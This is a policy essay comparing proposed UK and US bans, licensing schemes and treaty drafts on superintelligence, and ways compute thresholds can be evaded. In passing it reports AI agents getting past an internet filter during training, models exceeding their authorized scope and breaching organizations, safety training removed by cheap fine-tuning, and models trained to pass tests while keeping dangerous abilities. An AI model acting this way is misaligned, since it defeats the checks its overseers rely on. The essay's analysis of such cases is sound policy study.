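The draft makes it a crime to try to build superintelligence, even unsuccessfully, and also covers recklessness. If a developer's work materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or took it when a reasonable person wouldn't have. Breaking the rules on precautions would normally be enough to show this. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day it continued. The court would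 also order the model to be destroyed.

Inspectors could enter a laboratory, test its models without the company watching, and forbid the company to keep the details of the test, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The home secretary could also order a lawful activity to stop for up to six months at a time if a system's skills were becoming a danger to national security. The draft would apply if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, but not if the work was done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, therefore couldn't necessarily escape it by using computers in another country.

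Sobel and ControlAI had earlier sought a smaller measure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposed change to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency. More than ten members of Parliament from several parties supported the change. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a House of Lords debate on January 8 in which one speaker asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion a treaty against it.

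In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel says he has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Some of them may not vote for his bill, since they could support binding rules but oppose its life sentences. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

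Without the government's support, the bill had little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday, November 13, but it is unclear whether members debated it that day. The Commons considers private members' bills on only a few Fridays and often runs out of time before reaching those low on the list. Sobel's article suggests he mainly hoped to put pressure on ministers. He wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

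### Draft treaties

The UK draft would require the home secretary to seek a treaty for a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. The treaty should include inspections and ways to get other countries to join. Two longer proposals describe what such a treaty might contain.

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, in October 2024. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. These laws would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environments, and would require licenses for powerful models. In the second phase, a treaty would create an International AI Safety Commission to set and enforce limits, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory called GUARD to do advanced research under controlled conditions. The third phase is about developing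 powerful AI safely and sharing its benefits.

GUARD would share its discoveries with members to give countries a reason to join. But it would put the world's most advanced AI research in one institution. Ethics critics who already object to a few companies deciding what AI is for would want to know who decided that at GUARD.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under an earlier name, published a draft agreement that would do more to stop research and less to organize it. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using today's models if they were safe. A technical body would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

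Monitoring would start at clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This threshold is far smaller than a modern data center, but it would make the forbidden runs very slow to do in secret. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the rule wouldn't reliably catch the smaller runs.

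Research is much harder to verify than chips, because a large data center can be detected by its electricity use, while a method for training models more cheaply can fit in an email. MIRI wants to ban research that advances superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and to enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers. The computation limit probably won't last without some such rule, but the rule would subject ordinary scientific papers to inspection. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

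### Licensing and voluntary testing

Licensing is less drastic than a ban because it lets development continue. Aguirre's risk tiers and the charters in Sanders's bill would be forms of licensing. Amodei's proposed law resembles licensing, since the authorities could block a model's training or deployment.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would stop short of banning or licensing advanced AI. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program or pay at least $1 million a day. According to CongressDocket, testers would try to get around a model's safeguards, and the department would give the developer a report on the risks. The program as described would not itself decide whether a system was safe enough to sell. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the energy secretary would have to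 send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Trump's executive orders rely on cooperation instead. In June 2026 he created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

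Government testers might find that a new model will help a novice attack a power grid. Under the voluntary process, they can tell the company, which will probably listen, but the company can still release the model or decline to share the next one. The 2025 bill would require the company to take part, and Sanders's charter system would let the department refuse to approve the model. But the voluntary process can start before Congress agrees on anything, and companies may speak more frankly to testers who can't punish them.

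### What the ethics critics would get

None of these measures would require a company to say what its system is for, so it could still promise that a chatbot below the limits will help anyone with anything. The proposals would mostly leave narrow AI alone, which suits organizations like Te Hiku, but they wouldn't fund recordings, transcription or shared computers. They also wouldn't address data workers' wages or discriminatory fraud scores. The data-center moratorium comes closer to addressing the ethics critics' concerns about scaling, since it would apply regardless of what the computers were running.

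Licensing could do more than a ban for critics who want well-scoped systems. The new department in Sanders's bill would write its own rules for reviewing models, and it could require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, as Khlaaf proposes. Companies would then have to list the uses, which is close to what Gebru and Torres want. However, the sponsors don't promise this, and an agency created by Congress to prevent human extinction might give it little priority.

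The bans might also help small developers a little by slowing their rivals. An investor who expects general models to improve quickly has a reason to avoid a company that translates only Tigrinya. The investor would have less reason to avoid it if the law kept general models at roughly their present level, but the company would still have to raise money.

### Whether bans freeze useful research

The main objection to the bans, that they would stop good research along with the dangerous kind, seems overstated for biology. AlphaFold's training took far less than 10²⁵ operations, and even Evo 2, the large DNA model, used about a fifth of that number. The pause in the US bill would not stop either model on the basis of computation, but it would stop work on the largest general models. That loss would be serious if Amodei is right that those are the models that will cure most diseases.

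The objection is stronger against the UK draft, particularly for security and safety research. A company might want to train a model to break into hospital networks by itself so that it can find security holes before criminals do. A safety team might train a manipulative model to learn how to detect one. Both would be trying to improve a listed skill, and good intentions are no defense under the draft.

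ControlAI could reply that the draft requires the rules on precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers to explain every six months why those rules are no stricter than necessary. People who reported accidents could also get protection if they had taken the prescribed measures. These provisions would help a company whose coding model accidentally became better at hacking. They wouldn't clearly help the two deliberate projects, because the proportionality requirement applies to the regulations and not to the main offense. An exemption for approved research in secure facilities would fix most of this, though it would in effect add a license to the ban.

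### Whether licenses entrench large companies

Narayanan and Kapoor object that approving only a few developers concentrates power. A safety review costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one, but the large company can spread the expense over far more customers. It can also hire former officials and influence how an agency writes its rules.

Supporters can answer that only companies training very large models would need a license. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay that can probably afford a $1 million review but might not be able to afford a $20 million one, so the strength of the objection depends a good deal on how the agency designs the review. The objection will also get stronger if computation becomes cheaper and the threshold stays the same, because smaller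 companies will then cross it. Public money for independent evaluators would reduce the burden, as would fees that rise with a company's revenue.

A pause can also protect large companies, even if it involves no paperwork. If nobody may train a new model above the computation limit, companies that already have such models can keep selling them while newcomers can't build their own. How long this protection lasted would depend on how quickly newcomers found ways to match those models with less computation and so get around the limit.

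## Where the law could draw the line between narrow and general AI

A limit on computation could be easy or hard for newcomers to get around, depending on what the law counts. Because computation measures only a model's size, a limit could also catch very large models that are narrow. Legislators who want to restrict general AI but not narrow tools such as hospital dictation software could instead consider what a system is for, how many tasks it can do, which dangerous abilities it has, or what damage it could cause. The EU's AI Act and the American and British bills each combine several of these tests.

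### Intended purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company states a system's intended use, including the context and conditions. If the Act lists that use as high-risk, as it does screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients, the company must manage the risks, document the system and provide for human oversight before selling it. This comes close to Gebru and Torres's idea of a well-scoped system, but only for the listed uses.

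Because the company describes its own product, it can comply by writing a convenient description. American makers of laboratory tests have labeled some of them "for research use only", which exempts them from most FDA requirements, and sold them to laboratories that used them on patients. The AI Act makes this harder by counting advertisements and sales statements as evidence of a product's purpose. If a hospital ignores the maker's instructions and uses a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, the Act gives the hospital the legal duties of a provider. That seems fair, except that the hospital can't inspect the training of a model it only rents.

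### Range of tasks

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the company sells them. A general model therefore still counts as general-purpose if a company puts it behind a form that only accepts contracts. Developers of general-purpose models must, among other things, publish a summary of their training data, which is part of what the "Stochastic Parrots" authors asked for in 2023.

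Nobody has agreed on what counts as one task, which makes it hard to separate narrow AI from general AI. Answering questions about tax and medicine could be one task, two, or several thousand. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a simpler proxy, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly that much computation.

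The Commission calls this criterion indicative and gives exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks well. Large models that only play chess or only simulate the weather are also outside the definition.

The exceptions are sensible, but they bring back the problem of counting tasks. If a developer extends the speech model to summarize recordings, then answer questions about them, then draft replies, the model becomes general-purpose at some point, but the guidelines don't specify when. The developer judges this first, before release, and the Commission can disagree later. A developer could keep a model classified as narrow by testing and advertising a few tasks and never looking for others. Since models pick up abilities that nobody planned, a developer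 might even do this by accident.

### Training computation

The advantage of computation over the other measures of ability is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer needs to know only the number of chips, their speed and the hours they will run, or the sizes of the model and its training data.

The EU and the US bill both set a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category. The US bill would instead bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system until the pause ended, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and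 superintelligence ban*.

A rival 2025 Senate bill, which would require federal testing, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Changing that definition would take a rule from the energy secretary and the approval of Congress, according to CongressDocket. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, falls between the two American thresholds. ControlAI's British draft sets no numerical threshold. It would require ministers to monitor computing capacity and leaves the details to regulations.

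A developer can stay under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁴, which produces nearly the same model. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, so a company that trained a model partly with whole-number arithmetic might claim that those steps don't count. The US bill rules out that argument by counting "integer or floating-point" operations.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

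Even if every developer reports honestly, a fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, in *t* months a developer will need 10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations to match what 10²⁵ operations achieve today.

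| Halving time | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² | $95,000 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | $620,000 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |

The last column assumes that 10²⁵ operations cost $14 million now and that computing gets no cheaper. Even on the slowest estimate, a small company could afford in three years to match a model trained at the threshold today, using far fewer operations than the threshold.

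The Standard reports that under the US bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. On the middle estimate, the first adjustment should cut it to 3.5 × 10²⁴. But repeated cuts would bring large narrow models under the rule. After three years the threshold would be 4.4 × 10²³, less than half the compute used for the Commission's example of a speech model. To keep up with better algorithms without covering large narrow models, the department would need a second test based on what a model does.

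The rate is disputed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past gain came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that this change helped large models far more than small ones. If they are right, a developer with little computing power will catch up more slowly than the table implies, and the threshold will last longer.

### Getting more from a smaller model

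Developers can also give a model abilities that don't come from the training run the law measures. In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6 percent on a competition mathematics exam, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

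DeepSeek's fine-tuning took very little computation. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, it used about 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Alibaba's original training, on up to 18 trillion tokens, used about 3.5 × 10²⁴, or about 2,300 times as much. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used far less than that, although it changed what the model could do.

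Aguirre proposes that a law could also count the larger model's computation. That works when one company owns both models, but it is much harder to enforce when a developer collects answers from a rival's chatbot, because the developer may not know how much computation was used to train that chatbot.

The third way around the threshold is to use more computation when the model runs. Andy Jones found in 2021 that each tenfold increase in training computation let programs that play the board game Hex perform equally well with about 15 times less computation during play. A developer could therefore train with a tenth of the computation and compensate by using about 15 times more during play. Language models won't follow the same ratio exactly, but the effect is similar. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it did more reasoning, with no change in its training computation.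 Aguirre's limit on operations per second is meant to cover this, but the EU and American thresholds don't cover it.

### Dangerous capabilities

Since the same amount of training computation can produce such different abilities, it makes sense to test the abilities directly. The US bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Developers would have to submit plans to the new department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public.

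Some of this is broad enough to cover harmless programs. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceives humans by bluffing. The department would have to write a narrower rule, perhaps one that covers only deceiving the people who supervise a system.

Under the British draft, developers would have to avoid any "material" improvement in the four skills it lists, such as hacking. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence available at the time. Ministers could set test scores that count as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence. Two experts could easily disagree about a model that solves 30 percent of a set of hacking problems when its predecessor solved 25 percent.

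The draft also requires developers to manage unlisted abilities that are likely to improve the listed ones. A model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking, and one that writes more convincing essays may manipulate people better. A rule about four skills could therefore cover a large part of what a general model does, while hardly affecting a speech-transcription model. Although this clause doesn't refer to generality, in practice it may separate narrow AI from general AI better than the EU's definition does.

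Testers can measure a model's abilities only once it exists, partway through training at the earliest, which is late for a law meant to stop anyone from building it. Developers can also prepare for the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI company could pass without detecting the test, by training a model to refuse dangerous requests while leaving the underlying ability in place. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

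### Outcome

The British bill's main prohibition depends on what a system could do to the state. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that can cause serious damage to national security by being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Pinsent Masons quotes nearly identical wording from the bill that Sobel presented. The earlier amendment on shutting down data centers had a stricter definition. As ControlAI quotes it, a system would have to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

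Neither definition mentions intelligence. A fairly stupid program that spread through police networks, adapted to each defense and shut down emergency dispatch might count as superintelligence under the draft if the damage was serious enough. That is an odd use of the word, but perhaps not a flaw in the law, because Parliament would presumably want to prohibit such a program anyway.

The larger problem is proof, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the British army. A court would have to rely on expert predictions or wait for the damage. A developer who suspects that its model is dangerous would also have a reason not to investigate, because the draft judges recklessness by what a reasonable person with "the same knowledge" would have done. A company that ran no tests would know less and might be harder to convict. The draft limits this advantage by having courts also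 consider what information was available to the developer and whether it ignored warnings.

### Four systems under the five tests

The first of four systems to compare is a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the Commission's example. The second is a protein-design model of about the same size, such as ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. The third is a chatbot that only answers questions, based on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fourth consists of 20 narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a controller that passes work between them and can act online.

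| Test | Speech transcription | Protein design | General chatbot | Narrow models with a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Narrow | Narrow | As broad as its maker says | Depends on how its maker describes it |
| Range of tasks | Narrow | Narrow | General | Each part narrow, the whole general |
| Training computation (10²⁵) | Below | Below | Above | Each part below, the total above |
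| Dangerous capabilities | Probably none | May help design a toxin | May help with weapons or hacking | Possible even if every part passes alone |
| Outcome (UK draft) | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it could defeat the authorities |

The speech model is the easy case, and only the Commission's 10²³ criterion causes any doubt about it.

The protein model passes the first three tests because its danger has little to do with breadth or size. The AI Act might not apply to it at all, since the Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. The American and British tests for dangerous capabilities give different results for it. The US bill would cover a system that helps someone design a biological weapon. The British draft covers the ability to develop one "independently", with people playing a nominal part, but a biologist who picks the target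 and makes the protein in a laboratory plays a large part. The outcome test probably excludes the model as well because, although a toxin could kill many people, the damage wouldn't come from the model's ability to defeat the authorities.

The chatbot is general by any ordinary standard, yet its maker could describe its purpose as "everyday assistance" and avoid the EU's high-risk list. It also falls outside the outcome test as long as it only answers questions. If the company lets it run commands and use a web browser, it might fall under that test, although the model and its training computation would be the same. The British test therefore takes account of autonomy, which thresholds for training computation don't measure.

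The controller is the hardest part to classify because some tests apply to a system's parts and others to the whole system. The AI Act defines a general-purpose system as one based on a general-purpose model. Read literally, this definition excludes a system made entirely of narrow models, even if customers can use it for almost anything. Drexler's collection of services could be such a system.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a controller that can take any request in ordinary language and plan the steps needs broad abilities of its own. In HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, the controller was ChatGPT, which chose among specialized models on Hugging Face and combined their results. A system like that contains a general-purpose model, so the Act's definition covers it. A narrow controller, such as a menu, would leave the planning to the user. But a developer could distill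 a planner small enough to fall below 10²³ operations and argue that nothing in the system was general-purpose. Legislators could prevent this by applying the tests to the finished product as well as to each model inside it.

### Whether anyone can define superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence exist, but opponents of a ban often object that none is agreed on, so nobody could obey or enforce the ban. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, said that Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI had the best one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). It is harder to say whether a court could apply such a definition.

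As its sponsors describe it in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the US bill defines a system as superintelligent if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or if it could "destroy or disempower humanity". The second is an outcome test and has the same problem of proof as the British one. The first doesn't specify which people to compare the system with or who lists the domains. A regulator could use Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and ask whether a model outperforms experts in at least six, but another reasonable list might give a different answer for the same model.

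Small changes in wording also affect which systems the law would cover. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains. Including "match" would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence, and arguably some products already on sale. The summary also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, such as through cheap fine-tuning. The shorter definition in Common Dreams doesn't mention modification.

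Still, laws often use imperfect definitions, and British drug law shows that these can be usable even when they cover too little or too much. For decades Parliament banned substances by listing them, or families of them, but chemists kept altering molecules to produce legal ones with similar effects. The lists missed these new drugs much as a computation threshold misses distilled models. The Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 instead covered anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by acting on the nervous system, which was so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and food.

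The objection is stronger when the penalty is prison, because people need to know in advance what would make them criminals. The phrase "most domains" is a poor basis for a 20-year sentence. It would work better as a standard for a regulator that examines a model and tells the developer to stop before anyone faces prosecution. A computation threshold could determine which developers have to submit models for examination, provided that the regulator could also call in smaller models that showed dangerous abilities. A company wrongly covered by the threshold would lose some time and money on tests, but its researchers would not risk prison for misjudging what "most domains" meant.

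## Whether one company or country can stop while others continue

Even a law that perfectly separated narrow AI from general AI would bind only people within its jurisdiction. If AGI gives whoever builds it a decisive advantage, a country that stops will leave AGI to a rival, perhaps a less careful one, rather than prevent it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

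Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a subtler version of this argument in 2024, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He took the danger of losing control seriously and thought it was a reason to go faster. He reasoned that a country with a large lead could use some of that time to work on safety, while a country level with its rival couldn't do so without falling behind.

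The objection is weaker for companies than for countries. If OpenAI stops alone, its customers and researchers may move to Anthropic or Google. But all three are American, and Congress could stop them together, so none would fall behind the others. Nobody can pass such a law for both the United States and China. A government may also fear having to take orders from whoever wins the race, whereas a company that loses it loses mostly money. These differences may be why companies that want less regulation prefer to talk about China, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it asked for relief from state laws.

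### Two payoff tables

Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, treat the dispute as a game between two countries. Each country either races to build superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and, in the harshest version, 0 if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries get −*C*, where *C* measures how bad this outcome is relative to how good winning is.

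The paper assumes a 15 percent chance that a country that races and wins will lose control of its AI. With evenly matched countries and the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, its formula gives a racing country an 82 percent chance of beating one that pauses. If losing control is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), a country that races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

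| Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Two rival countries deciding whether to race for AGI or pause face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both paused than if both raced.

Aguirre does not think the winner would benefit. His website, Keep the Future Human, promotes an essay arguing that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". We can represent this view by assuming that anyone who races and wins always loses control, while *C* and the chances of winning stay the same.

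| Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.64 |
| Race | −0.82 | −1.00 |

Pausing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Pausing doesn't protect a country from a rival that races and wins, but racing would only make the disaster more likely. If nobody could ever build superintelligence safely, the two figures for pausing would fall to 0 and −0.82, but pausing would still be better.

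Most governments probably aren't certain of either premise. If the risk is 15 percent, then whatever its rival does, a country should race when *C* is below about 1.6 and pause when *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, a country does best to copy its rival, so each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Someone who expects human extinction will put *C* far above 8.9, while someone who expects a serious but limited accident may put it below 1.6.

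A large lead changes the result. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader should then pause even if the other country races, but the country behind should race even if the leader pauses. This weakens the case for expecting China to follow an American pause.

Roussel and colleagues show that stopping can be in a country's interest, but not that it currently is. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers. They model only two countries, each as a single rational player. But a president may care more about the next election than about the country's interest, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

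Aschenbrenner would reply to the second table that a lead lets the winner reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States won and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They also think a race would make war more likely over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.

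Many ethics critics would reject both tables, arguing that if AGI is a fantasy, a country that gives it up loses nothing. That argument is less persuasive for today's general models, because they can already break into computer systems and a rival would want that ability whether or not anyone called it AGI.

### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials mostly talk as if there is a race. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He also called his country the world leader in superintelligence (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence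 Regulations at APEC Meeting*). His administration now uses that word for all AI, so the claim doesn't show that he wants to build what Aguirre fears.

American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for supremacy. It then tightened them again days before the November summit.

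It is harder to tell whether China is racing. Xi Jinping said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control", but a government could say that and still race. Better evidence that it isn't racing is that China does not talk publicly as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China is racing was created and promoted almost entirely by American-linked people and organizations.

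The American Enterprise Institute points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. His announcement shows that a large Chinese company has this goal, but not that the Chinese government does. Rendall and colleagues rely on public behavior, so they can't rule out a secret program. They also warn that China may start racing if it believes the United States already is.

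In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

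Even the incident channel planned by the US and China needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two governments evidently share some fears about accidents and weapons, but neither has announced that it will limit its models' capabilities.

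### The company pauses

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 provide some evidence about whether one company can stop alone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

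Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations, announced its own measures on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. OpenAI did not say when it would resume, only that it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

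Rivals did not stop in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, so rivals will sometimes follow a company's example when it doesn't require them to stop.

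These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its work for a few weeks and still release a new model soon afterward. They provide little evidence about abandoning AGI, since each company stopped because its own agents had misbehaved and intended to resume. A two-week pause is also too short to show whether customers would leave a company that stopped for two years.

### Chips, data centers and smaller training runs

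If each country would pause only when it trusted the other to do the same, a pause depends largely on whether inspectors could detect cheating. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, thinks they could. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of these chips. The largest data centers use as much power as a small city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

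This works best for very large training runs. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000 chips. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would need about 400 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the US bill, would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and could fit inside an ordinary data center. If the computation needed keeps halving every eight months, then three years from now about 130 chips could match that run in the same 100 days.

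Miotti accepts that this could make monitoring impossible within a few years and treats it as a reason to act soon. Rendall and colleagues also expect developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips would therefore have to achieve its purpose before then, or inspectors would need another way to find out what researchers were doing.

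Inspectors would also have to know who was using the chips. On November 16 the Trump administration announced that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The licenses were meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers outside China. A treaty could require data-center owners to identify their customers. But Chinese companies such as Huawei also design AI chips, and a count of Nvidia's would not include those chips.

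Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let a developer skip the large training run. The fine-tuning that DeepSeek used to improve Alibaba's model would take a single chip about 43 days at the same speed, and no satellite could detect that. But DeepSeek was passing on skills from its own larger model. If nobody trained more capable models, there would be less to pass on. Open weights are therefore a bigger obstacle to withdrawing today's models than to preventing superintelligence.

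### Edited babies and Soviet anthrax

Scientists have held back a technology before without a treaty. In December 2015, an international summit that the American, British and Chinese academies helped organize declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same conditions for developing superintelligence. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No country rushed to do the same, and there have been no confirmed births from gene-edited embryos outside his project, though American startups have begun raising money for research toward them.

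The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly violated it, expanding its biological weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

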